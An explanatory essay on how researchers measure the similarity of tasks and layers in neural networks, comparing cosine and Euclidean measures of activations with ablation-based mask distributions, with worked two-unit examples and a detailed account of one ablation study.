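# Measuring how similar tasks and representations are inside neural networks

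## What is compared when two tasks or two layers are called similar

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (also known as neurons), and at any moment each unit carries one number, its activation. A layer's activations for a given input or task, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, so a layer of 24 units gives a list of 24 numbers. Researchers measure similarity inside a network by comparing these vectors, or by comparing how the network's performance changes when they alter the activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of these comparisons, including studying how networks change during learning and how extra width or depth affects them.

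Many networks perform more than one task, so some part of the network has to carry information about which task applies. The activation vector that carries this information is the task representation. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a small network of this kind in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. Its input is an animal and a class of features. For example, "elephant" and "category" should produce the output "is an animal". A separate layer of 24 units holds the task representation.

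Within a single layer, the activation vectors for two tasks come from the same units, so the third number in one vector corresponds to the third number in the other. Units in two different layers have no natural correspondence, even when the layers are the same size. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both layers and compare two tables, each with a row for every input and a column for every unit. Klabunde and colleagues define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such tables and returns a score. Choosing the function also means deciding which differences between the tables to ignore. Most measures ignore the order of the columns, because the numbering of units is arbitrary, and many also ignore rotations.

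### Similarity, distance and correlation

A similarity increases as two things become more alike, while a distance decreases and is zero when they coincide. Klabunde and colleagues use "similarity measure" for both because they consider the two concepts generally equivalent. This is harmless for most purposes, but a similarity and a distance that match perfectly on which pairs are close will have a correlation of −1, not 1. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only for identical items, and is never larger between two items than the sum of their distances to a third. Some measures called distances don't meet all these conditions.

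Researchers in this field use correlation both as a measure of similarity and to check whether two other measures agree. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of paired numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a rising line). It equals the covariance of the lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. One or two outlying pairs can change it greatly, and a curved relation lowers it even when one quantity always rises with the other. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a paper on medical statistics, gives an example of a perfectly monotone relation with a Pearson correlation of only 0.78. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed after replacing each number with its rank in its own list. It equals 1 whenever the two lists put the pairs in the same order, even if the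 relation is curved.

### Similar activations and shared dependence

A network may perform two tasks differently even if their activation vectors are nearly the same, because a unit can have a high activation that makes no difference to the task.

Whether two tasks produce similar activations is a separate question from whether they depend on the same units. Recording the activations is enough to answer the first question, which is observational. The second is causal, so answering it requires changing the units and measuring the effect on performance in each task.

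Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the distinction on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the top is counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Their example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes refusals, that is better evidence, but only for the conditions tested, and it does not show that this layer is *the* mechanism of refusal.

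The most important intervention for comparing tasks is ablation, which means setting one or more units to zero to see what the network loses. A mask is a string of 0s and 1s, one per unit, where 0 means the unit is ablated and 1 means it is left unchanged. Two units have four possible masks, and each additional unit doubles the number.

Setting a unit to zero is convenient but not neutral, because ablating a unit whose value is already near zero changes little, whatever the unit's role. Some researchers instead use an average value or the value from a different input. Removing almost any part of a network also does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set of the same size and the same mix of parts. They count only the excess damage as evidence that the chosen parts matter.

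Ablating units one at a time can also mislead. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ablated parts of a very small network that plays Space Invaders. Removing one particular neuron, with all its connections, had almost no effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other single connection. When they ablated many combinations and averaged each neuron's contribution over them, that same neuron was the most influential in the network. They also found pairs of elements in which a second lesion restored what the first had disrupted, a pattern known in animal brains as the Sprague effect. A causal comparison of tasks should therefore examine combinations of units, which is the reason for working with whole masks.

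### How far the two answers come apart

A fair amount of evidence suggests that recording a unit's activity does not reliably show how much the network depends on it. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a network to continue a chaotic time series and found a node whose activity barely fluctuated but whose contribution to the output was large. Later operations in the network had transformed its weak signal. In language models, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used a contrast between hard and easy arithmetic to find the most and least active 1% of units. Across 11 models, switching off the least active units lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than switching off the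 most active ones. The choice of contrast may partly explain this result, since it covered only addition and subtraction.

Two studies compared the two kinds of evidence for attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words in a text. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the heads of four models in two ways. The first ranking was by how similar a head's outputs were for prompts about the same concept, such as opposites or plurals, regardless of language and format. The second was by how much a head's outputs, when copied into a scrambled prompt, raised the probability of the correct answer. The two top-20 lists never shared more than four heads, and in one model they shared none. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) scored heads by how closely their outputs resembled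 human brain recordings on a pattern-completion task. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between that score and a head's causal effect averaged 0.017. Removing the causally ranked heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, compared with at most 12.8 points more for the brain-like heads.

These four studies show that the units or heads that stand out in recordings are not necessarily the ones that performance depends on. None of the studies measures the similarity of two tasks, and their results are a reason for caution about activation-based comparisons of tasks but do not refute them.

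Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest causal evidence so far that tasks can share mechanisms. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models. The tasks came from four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. When they disabled the neurons important for one task and tested the model on another, accuracy fell by 25.9% if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% if they did not.

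Whether two tasks appear to share parts of a network depends on what counts as a part. Li and Subramani ran cross-ablations on six tasks and five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating a task's own parts reduced its performance only slightly more than ablating another task's parts. The gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for choosing the parts. When the parts were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Two tasks can therefore rely on the same components but on different neurons inside them.

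Even single units may be the wrong things to compare. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs task X and spares task Y while another lesion does the reverse. In one type of recurrent network, ablating units gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00 for two tasks with no computation in common. Ablating directions (weighted mixtures of many units) gave 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. The tasks were therefore separable, but not by individual units. Masks that switch units on and off, and measures that rely on such masks, cannot detect this kind of separation.

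A third kind of similarity, functional similarity, is easy to confuse with shared dependence. Klabunde and colleagues use the term for whether two networks give similar outputs for the same inputs, regardless of what happens in between. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, in simple linear networks, neither functional nor representational similarity implies the other. A network that must also tolerate noise in its parameters has less freedom in its representations, which must then be specific to the task.

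### Five measures

Two of the five measures that Nam and colleagues compared work on activation vectors and address the observational question. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, so it depends on their directions, not their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their end points.

The other three measures use ablation experiments to address the causal question. Two of them need a mask distribution for each task, which gives each mask a higher probability the better the network performs the task under it. Symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two mask distributions weight the same masks, averaged over the two directions of comparison. Wasserstein distance is the smallest total distance, weighted by the amount of probability moved, needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance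 between two masks grows with the number of units on which they differ. Mask-performance correlation (MPC) correlates the network's accuracies on the two tasks across all masks, without using a mask distribution.

Nam and colleagues favor the mask-based approach, arguing that raw activations mix variation that matters for the task with variation that does not. But only an experiment can show whether the two groups of measures disagree in a given network. If high activation and causal importance happen to go together in that network, cosine similarity might rank pairs of tasks in much the same order as a causal measure would.

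### An example with two units

The differences are easier to see in an invented network small enough to work through by hand. Its task representation has two units, which gives four masks, always listed in the order 11, 10, 01, 00. Mask 10, for instance, keeps unit 1 on and sets unit 2 to zero. Each task has two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Activation vector | Accuracy under 11 | Under 10 | Under 01 | Under 00 |
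|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| E | – | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Tasks A and C have almost the same activations, with both units high, but A needs only unit 1 and C needs only unit 2. Unit 2 has an activation of 0.8 in task A, though turning it off would not affect accuracy. Its activation is quite different in task B, yet every ablation affects A and B identically because neither task uses unit 2. Comparing only activations would therefore pair A with C, while comparing only accuracies after ablation would pair A with B.

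Tasks D and E have no activation vectors because they are used only for the mask-based measures. The network succeeds at D when both units are on or both are off. Ablating either unit alone makes it fail, and ablating the other as well restores success, which is a simple case of the Sprague effect. The network succeeds at E when exactly one unit is on, so it fails when intact and improves when either unit alone is ablated. Similarly, two of the single-neuron lesions in Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network improved the score. In both D and E, whether a unit helps depends entirely on the state of the other unit. Averaged over that state, switching a unit off doesn't change accuracy in either task, even though D succeeds under exactly the masks where E fails.

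## Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between activation vectors

Both measures compare two activation vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) from the same n units. The length of a vector, written ‖x‖, is the square root of x₁² + … + xₙ². The dot product x·y multiplies each unit's two activations and adds the results, giving x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ.

- Cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)
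- Euclidean distance: d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Euclidean distance is a metric, but the "cosine distance" that many researchers use, 1 − cosine, is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between the outer two is 1, while the distances from each to the middle vector add up to only 0.59.

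In the two-unit network, task A has the activations (0.9, 0.8) and task B has (0.9, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.81 + 0.08 = 0.89. Their lengths are 1.204 and 0.906, so their cosine similarity is 0.816. The Euclidean distance between them is √(0² + 0.7²) = 0.700. Task C has the activations (0.8, 0.9), and the same arithmetic gives the remaining values.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Do the tasks use the same unit? |
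|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.816 | 0.700 | Yes, unit 1 |
| A–C | 0.993 | 0.141 | No |
| B–C | 0.743 | 0.806 | No |

Both measures make A and C the closest pair by a wide margin, although the two tasks depend on different units.

### When the two measures agree

Multiplying out the squares in the Euclidean formula gives d² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, so

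d² = 2(1 − cos(x, y)).

When vectors are scaled to length 1, the distance between them falls whenever their cosine rises, so the two measures rank all pairs identically and find the same nearest neighbors (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*). Scaling the vectors of the three example tasks this way changes their distances to 0.606 (A–B), 0.117 (A–C) and 0.717 (B–C), which puts the pairs in the same order as cosine does.

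Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which vectors are most similar when the vectors differ in length. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an invented example with three phrases: "cancer therapy" at (1, 0), "tumor treatment" at (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" at (0, 1). Multiplying the vector for "tumor treatment" by five leaves its cosine similarity with "cancer therapy" at 0.8 but increases the distance between them from 0.63 to 4.24. "Weather forecast", at a distance of 1.41, is then closer to "cancer therapy" than "tumor treatment" is.

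Whether to discard a vector's length depends on what the length encodes. In text search, Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, found that keeping the length of the document vectors while normalizing the query improved one search model's score on a reasoning-heavy benchmark by 72% over cosine. Cosine did better where the two items have interchangeable roles, as when rating how similar two sentences are. Two tasks are also interchangeable, but this only weakly favors cosine, because Feng and Watanabe trained their models with the similarity functions they were testing, and a task layer has no such training. In the network of Nam and colleagues, the overall size of a task's vector carries information that cosine partly loses. The sum of the vector's activations had a correlation of 0.922 with an ablation-based estimate of how widely the task's reliance is spread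 over units.

### Units that are active but unused

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both count every unit, whether or not the task needs it. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per unit, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so each unit's contribution is easy to see. For tasks A and C, each unit contributes 0.497, even though one of the two tasks would do just as well without it, so the score overstates their similarity. Euclidean distance instead overstates the difference between A and B, because the whole distance of 0.700 comes from unit 2, which neither task uses.

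This happens in trained networks too. Nam and colleagues used ablations to estimate how much each task relies on each unit, and compared this importance with the unit's activation. The correlation was 0.661, so more active units were generally more important, but many highly active units had low importance. Activation-based similarity is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks depend on the same units in this network.

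Nam and colleagues illustrate the problem by noting that, under cosine or Euclidean distance, the vector [1,1] is further from [0,0] than [0,1] is, even if the network makes no meaningful use of the second unit. This is true of Euclidean distance, which gives 1.41 and 1, but cosine is undefined here because a zero vector has no direction. The unused unit in the example should also be the first, since that is where [1,1] and [0,1] differ. If only the second is unused, [1,1] really is further from [0,0] in the unit the network uses. The vectors [1,1] and [1,0] illustrate the problem for both measures. If the second unit is unused, the tasks are identical in everything the network relies on, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71 and their Euclidean distance is 1.

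The slip has little effect on their results. The task layer uses sigmoid units, whose activations always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so none of the 36 tasks has a zero vector. The exception is an extra "null task" used in training, whose correct output is always zero. Its representation is a zero vector, so its cosine similarity to any other vector is undefined.

### Positive activations and centring

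Sigmoid units cause a different problem because their activations are all positive. Every term of the dot product is then positive, so the cosine can't fall below 0 and even unrelated tasks can score high. If activations were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product of two activations would be 1/4 and the average square 1/3, so the cosine over many units would be close to 0.75. The 0.743 for tasks B and C is therefore about what chance would produce, even though it looks like substantial similarity.

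The usual remedy is to centre the vectors by subtracting an average before computing the cosine. There are two ways to do this, and they can give opposite results.

One is to subtract from each vector the average of its own entries. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues, 2019) shows, by comparing the formulas, that this turns cosine into the Pearson correlation between the two lists of activations. The step hardly matters for the word embeddings examined in that paper (vectors that represent the meanings of words), because the entries of nearly every vector already average close to zero, but it matters a great deal for sigmoid activations. In the running example, the scores become 1 for A–B and −1 for both A–C and B–C. These scores match the units the tasks depend on only by luck, because with two units the correlation can only be 1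 or −1 and depends only on which unit is more active in each vector.

The other way is to subtract each unit's average across tasks. The cosines are then −0.97 for A–B, 0.93 for A–C and −0.99 for B–C, so A is again closer to C than to B. This kind of centring shifts all the vectors by the same amount, which leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes cosines, because cosines depend on where the zero point is. A published cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether and how the activations were centred.

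### A few very large dimensions

In language models, a few units can have activations so large that they dominate cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into per-unit terms in four models, including BERT and GPT-2, and named these units "rogue dimensions". The most extreme case was in two layers of XLNet, where one unit out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words.

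A unit with a large but constant activation would do limited harm, since it would raise all the scores together and largely preserve their order. So Timkey and van Schijndel checked whether the rogue dimensions determine which words score as similar. They recomputed the cosines without one unit. In the next-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. Euclidean distance had much the same problem. They then set units to zero one at a time and found that the units that dominated cosine did not dominate the model's predictions. Standardizing the units (subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the similarities closer to human judgments about words.

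Units with outsized activations can matter to a model's predictions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight more recent models and found between 4 and 38 units with extreme activations for most inputs. Setting these units to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in one Qwen model, but barely lowered it in two others. Removing as many random units never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the extreme units push the prediction towards very common words such as "the". The size of a unit's activation is thus poor evidence of whether the unit matters, and standardizing is a choice about what to compare as well as a technical correction.

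Large units distort similarity scores by different amounts in different models, and even within the same model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 among ten sentences on unrelated topics when the vectors came from the final internal state of Mamba, a model that condenses a text into a running summary. The mean was 0.453 when the vectors were averages of Mamba's outputs over each sentence.

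The most systematic test is *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text-embedding models. In ten of the models, the variation was spread over many directions, and no measure beat cosine by a usable margin. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels. Comparing the rank order of the activations instead of their values captured nearly all of this gain. Removing the ten most dominant directions eliminated 87% of the advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only about 10%. Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine in both groups of models.

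None of this threatens the small network of Nam and colleagues to the same degree, because a sigmoid unit cannot exceed 1.

### Scales that training leaves open

Even moderate differences in scale between units can be an accident of training. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a simple recommender system. The system learns a vector for every user and every item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying the first entry of every user vector by ten and dividing the first entry of every item vector by ten changes the cosines between items but not the predictions.

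The training objective determines whether the scale is fixed. Steck and colleagues analyzed two common objectives, which differ in how they penalize large values. When the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, every rescaling is an equally good solution, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one special case, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. When the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique, but nobody has shown that they are the best measure of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep networks have similar or worse problems.

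In a reply, Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but blames training rather than cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the entries would generally break that constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. Normalizing after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the vectors' directions. Steck and colleagues had already listed training with cosine among their remedies, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Another of their remedies works on a finished model. It compares users by the model's predicted interest in every item, which rescaling does not change, instead of by their learned vectors. Switching to Euclidean distance between the learned vectors does not help, because that distance also changes with the scales.

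The same argument applies to the task layer of Nam and colleagues. Each task has its own adjustable activation for every unit in that layer, so dividing all of a unit's activations by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten would leave every output unchanged. In the running example, doing this to unit 2 would raise the cosine between B and C from 0.743 to 0.995. It would not change the results of ablation, because setting the unit to zero removes the same contribution at either scale, and this is an advantage of mask-based measures. The argument shows only that the outputs do not determine the scales, and how uneven they become in practice is an empirical question.

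### Why the units must correspond

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both pair the entries of two vectors by position, which is valid when comparing two tasks in one layer of a network. Renumbering the units or rotating all the activation vectors together doesn't change the distances or angles between the tasks.

There is no basis for pairing the units of two separately trained networks by position. Suppose the two-unit network is copied exactly, but with its units listed in the other order. Task B's activation vector is (0.9, 0.1) in the original and (0.1, 0.9) in the copy, so the cosine similarity between them is 0.22 even though the networks are the same. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) therefore describes direct comparisons of independently trained networks as ill-defined until both are in a common coordinate system.

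In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared the vectors for about 20,000 words in two sets of word embeddings. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. They then described each word by its cosines with 300 shared reference words, computed separately within each set. The average cosine between a word's two descriptions was 0.86. The words are arranged similarly relative to one another in both sets, but comparing the raw coordinates doesn't show this.

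Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, found the same pattern in two vision networks of equal width trained on different data. The cosine similarity between their activations for the same images was extremely low, but the activations were highly similar by a measure that ignores rotations. Fitting the best rotation from one network to the other on 100 images raised the cosine similarity substantially.

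## Building a probability distribution over masks from ablation experiments

Ablation results do not depend on the arbitrary scales of the units, but a single ablation tests only one damaged version of the network. Nam and colleagues therefore tested every possible mask on every task. They then turned each task's accuracies into a probability distribution over masks, so any distance between probability distributions can serve as a distance between tasks.

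### The Integrated Semantics and Control model

*An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network to explain how people learn about objects and use different parts of that knowledge in different situations. For example, someone helping a friend move would group a guitar with a small bench, because one person can carry either, but would group it with the piano at a jam session. Psychologists had mostly modelled stored knowledge (semantics) and the selection of relevant knowledge (control) separately. Giallanza and colleagues wanted one network to learn both, even though each learning episode reveals only a few of an object's properties.

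The training data cover 350 objects and 2,896 features, mostly from a database in which people judged which properties apply to which objects. The features fall into 36 classes, and each class is a task. For a mouse, the size task should produce "small", and the parts task should produce features such as legs and whiskers. Nam and colleagues describe all 350 objects as animals, but Giallanza and colleagues list 13 categories, including fruits, vehicles, tools and musical instruments.

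The object feeds a layer of 64 units, and the task feeds the layer of 24 units that holds the task representation. Both layers feed another layer of 64 units, which combines object and task. The output layer has one unit per feature and receives input from the object layer and the combined layer. Since the object layer is the same for every task, it tends to activate all of an object's features, and the combined layer has to suppress the irrelevant ones.

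Giallanza and colleagues tested the network against human judgments about which of two objects was more similar to a third. Its object layer matched the majority's answer in 178 of 234 cases (76%), about as often as an average participant did. Tasks that sort the objects in similar ways also tended to have similar activation vectors in the task layer, with a correlation of 0.60. Cosine similarity therefore already partly reflects how the tasks relate in this network.

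Nam and colleagues trained ten copies and added the null task. The null task gives the fully ablated state a meaning, because it trains the network to output "no" for every feature when all the task units are off.

### From masks to accuracies

To test a mask, Nam and colleagues multiply the 24 task activations by the mask's 0s and 1s and run the network on all 350 objects. An output above 0.5 counts as "yes". For each mask and task, this gives 350 × 2,896 = 1,013,600 yes-or-no predictions.

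Most features are false for most objects, so a network that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. The accuracy score p therefore combines two rates:

p = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true features that the network marks "yes", and specificity is the share of false features that it marks "no". A sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 give a score of 0.885. Always answering "no" gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the score is 0.

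### From accuracies to probabilities

The obvious next step is Bayes' rule. If every mask is equally probable beforehand, the probability of a mask given a correct answer is proportional to the accuracy under that mask. A mask with an accuracy of 0.95 would then be only 1.9 times as probable as one with an accuracy of 0.50. Nam and colleagues judged such a distribution too flat to be useful, so they convert each accuracy to odds, p/(1 − p), before normalizing:

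P(mask) = odds under this mask / sum of the odds under all 2²⁴ masks

The odds are 19 for an accuracy of 0.95 and 1 for an accuracy of 0.50, so the ratio becomes 19 to 1.

This departs from Bayes' rule applied to accuracy, although Nam and colleagues keep the Bayesian notation and call the odds a likelihood. Odds can exceed 1, so they are not the probability of a correct answer. They are still a reasonable way to score a mask. If answers were independent and each had the same probability of being correct, the odds would be the average number of correct answers before the first error.

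Nam and colleagues justify using the odds partly by the sigmoid function, which turns the logarithm of the odds into a probability. The link is loose, because p summarizes about a million outputs and is not the output of a sigmoid unit. They also illustrate the flatness problem with a task whose chance accuracy is 50%, but chance on their own score is about 0, so a mask that fails completely gets little weight under either the odds or plain accuracy. The odds matter more for masks that work fairly well. A mask with an accuracy of 0.99 gets 11 times the weight of one with 0.90, compared with 1.1 times under plain accuracy.

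Nam and colleagues also considered treating the 1,013,600 predictions as independent trials, which would concentrate nearly all the probability on a few near-perfect masks. They chose odds weighting, which lies between the two extremes, because its results agreed better with other measures. One of those measures was cosine similarity, so the later agreement between cosine similarity and a mask-based distance is partly a result of this choice.

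The odds also need a small correction because they are infinite when p is 1. Nam and colleagues add one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary error when calculating each rate. This lowers the odds more for tasks with fewer true features. A perfect network reaches odds of about 22 on a task with 10 true features across all the objects, and about 700 on a task with 350. The task with 10 will tend to have a flatter mask distribution even if the network performs both perfectly, so differences in flatness between tasks partly reflect how many true features they have.

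In the two-unit example, an accuracy of 0.9 gives odds of 9 and an accuracy of 0.5 gives odds of 1. For each task, the masks' odds add up to 20, so each mask has a probability of 9/20 or 1/20. A unit's keep-probability is the sum of the probabilities of the masks that leave it on.

| Task | Mask 11 | Mask 10 | Mask 01 | Mask 00 | Keep-probability, unit 1 | Keep-probability, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
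| A and B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B now have identical representations, and C differs from both, as it should. Under plain accuracy weighting, the unit each task needs would have a keep-probability of only 0.64 instead of 0.9.

### How much a task relies on each unit

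A keep-probability near 1 means that the task needs the unit, and one near 0 means that the unit interferes with the task. If the unit makes no difference, good masks include it about half the time. Nam and colleagues turn this into a measure of importance using entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. For a keep-probability q,

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and the unit's importance is 1 − H(q). In task A, unit 1 has an importance of 0.53 and unit 2 has an importance of 0, although their activations are 0.9 and 0.8. Importance does not distinguish helpful units from harmful ones, since keep-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 0.53.

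Units that back each other up also get low scores. Suppose a task needs at least one of two units, so that accuracy is 0.9 unless both are off. Each unit then has a keep-probability of 0.64 and an importance of only 0.06, even though the network fails at the task when both are off.

The summed importance of all 24 units estimates how widely a task's reliance is spread. The equivalent for activations is the L1 norm, which sums their absolute values. The two totals have a correlation of 0.922, compared with 0.661 between importance and activation for single units, probably because many mismatches like the one in task A cancel out in the sum. They don't always cancel, though. Tasks A and B both have a total importance of 0.53, but their L1 norms are 1.7 and 1.0.

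The order in which the network learned its tasks provides a separate check. Nam and colleagues expected tasks learned early to rely on more units, because those tasks have to move the task vector away from the null task's zeros. They recorded when accuracy on each task first rose above 0. The absolute rank correlation with this order was 0.746 for the summed entropy of the units and 0.573 for the L1 norm, which measures total activation. With plain accuracy weighting, entropy did not track the learning order.

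### Dependence between units

Keep-probabilities leave out how units work together. In the table, D and E have the same keep-probabilities, and every unit has an importance of 0, although the two tasks succeed under opposite masks. To measure what the keep-probabilities miss, Nam and colleagues compare the entropy of the whole mask distribution with the sum of the entropies of its units:

entropy drop = 1 − H(mask) / [H(unit 1) + … + H(unit 24)]

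If the units are independent, the two quantities are equal and the drop is 0, as in tasks A, B and C. In tasks D and E, each of the two units has 1 bit of entropy, but the whole distribution has only 1.47 bits, so the drop is 27%.

Under odds weighting, the units are independent exactly when each one changes the log odds by a fixed amount, regardless of which other units are ablated. The entropy drop therefore measures interactions on the log-odds scale, and another weighting would give a different value for the same network.

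The average drop in the trained networks was 4.62%, from which Nam and colleagues conclude that the task representations are mostly modular. This fairly describes the distribution as a whole, but it does not rule out strong interactions between a few units, because the percentage makes interactions look smaller when many units are irrelevant. If two units behaved as in task D and the other 22 made no difference, the drop would be only 2.2%, even though the task depended entirely on the interaction between those two. With 24 units, a drop of 4.62% could represent up to 1.1 bits, about as much as two such pairs.

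Another result suggests that most of the information lies in many small contributions. Knowing whether one unit is on or off in a successful mask reduces uncertainty about the task by about 4.21%, while knowing the whole mask reduces it by 82.6%. Twenty-four such contributions would add up to 101%, more than the whole mask provides, so the units' information overlaps somewhat, and special combinations of units are not needed to explain the total.

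### The cost of testing every mask

A layer of 24 units has 16,777,216 masks. Testing them all on 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor). A layer with ten more units would have 1,024 times as many masks and need about 100,000 GPU-hours at the same speed.

To use less compute, Nam and colleagues trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a reward. Here the object is a mask and the reward is its odds. The GFlowNet starts with all units on, and at each step it either turns one off or stops. It needs only about 1% of the compute because it learns from a small share of the masks and generalizes to the rest.

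The standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution by randomly changing one mask into another. Nam and colleagues rejected it partly because dependence between units would slow it down. The small entropy drop weakens this argument for their network, and they did not test the two methods against each other.

They compared 100,000 masks drawn from the GFlowNet with the true distribution, using three measures. Pearson correlation compares how often each mask occurs. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a variant of KL divergence that stays finite when a mask is missing from one sample. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how similar different masks are. For each measure, they checked whether the GFlowNet's average result fell inside the 95% interval for samples from the true distribution.

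| Measure | Tasks with the GFlowNet's mean inside the interval | Tasks with overlapping intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 27.8% (10 of 36) | 44.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 16.7% (6 of 36) | 41.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | 8.33% (3 of 36) | 13.9% |

An exact sampler should pass on nearly every task, so all three measures detect an error, but they give different counts of the tasks affected. The error is small on all three, and on a plot the GFlowNet's results look almost the same as the true ones. The pass rates show how easily each measure detects the error but are a poor guide to its size. Wasserstein distance may be more sensitive because it can use near matches. These help when samples share few identical masks, as may happen with two samples of 100,000 from nearly 17 million masks.

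The method becomes harder to train as the number of units grows, because the GFlowNet makes more decisions before each mask is scored. Researchers have worked on this problem in other applications, and *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists several methods that shorten the sequence of steps or reduce the number of samples needed.

### Do the masks reveal what the intact network uses?

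Ablation is an intervention, so the mask distribution contains causal evidence about how accuracy changes when zeros replace activations in the task layer. Inferring how the intact network performs a task requires the further assumption that a zero only removes a unit's contribution.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why this assumption can fail. Replacing a value deletes information, but it may also "spoof" later layers by giving them misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant that raised the loss least. For the median component of the language model GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, this raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zeroing did. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement rather than from deleting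 information.

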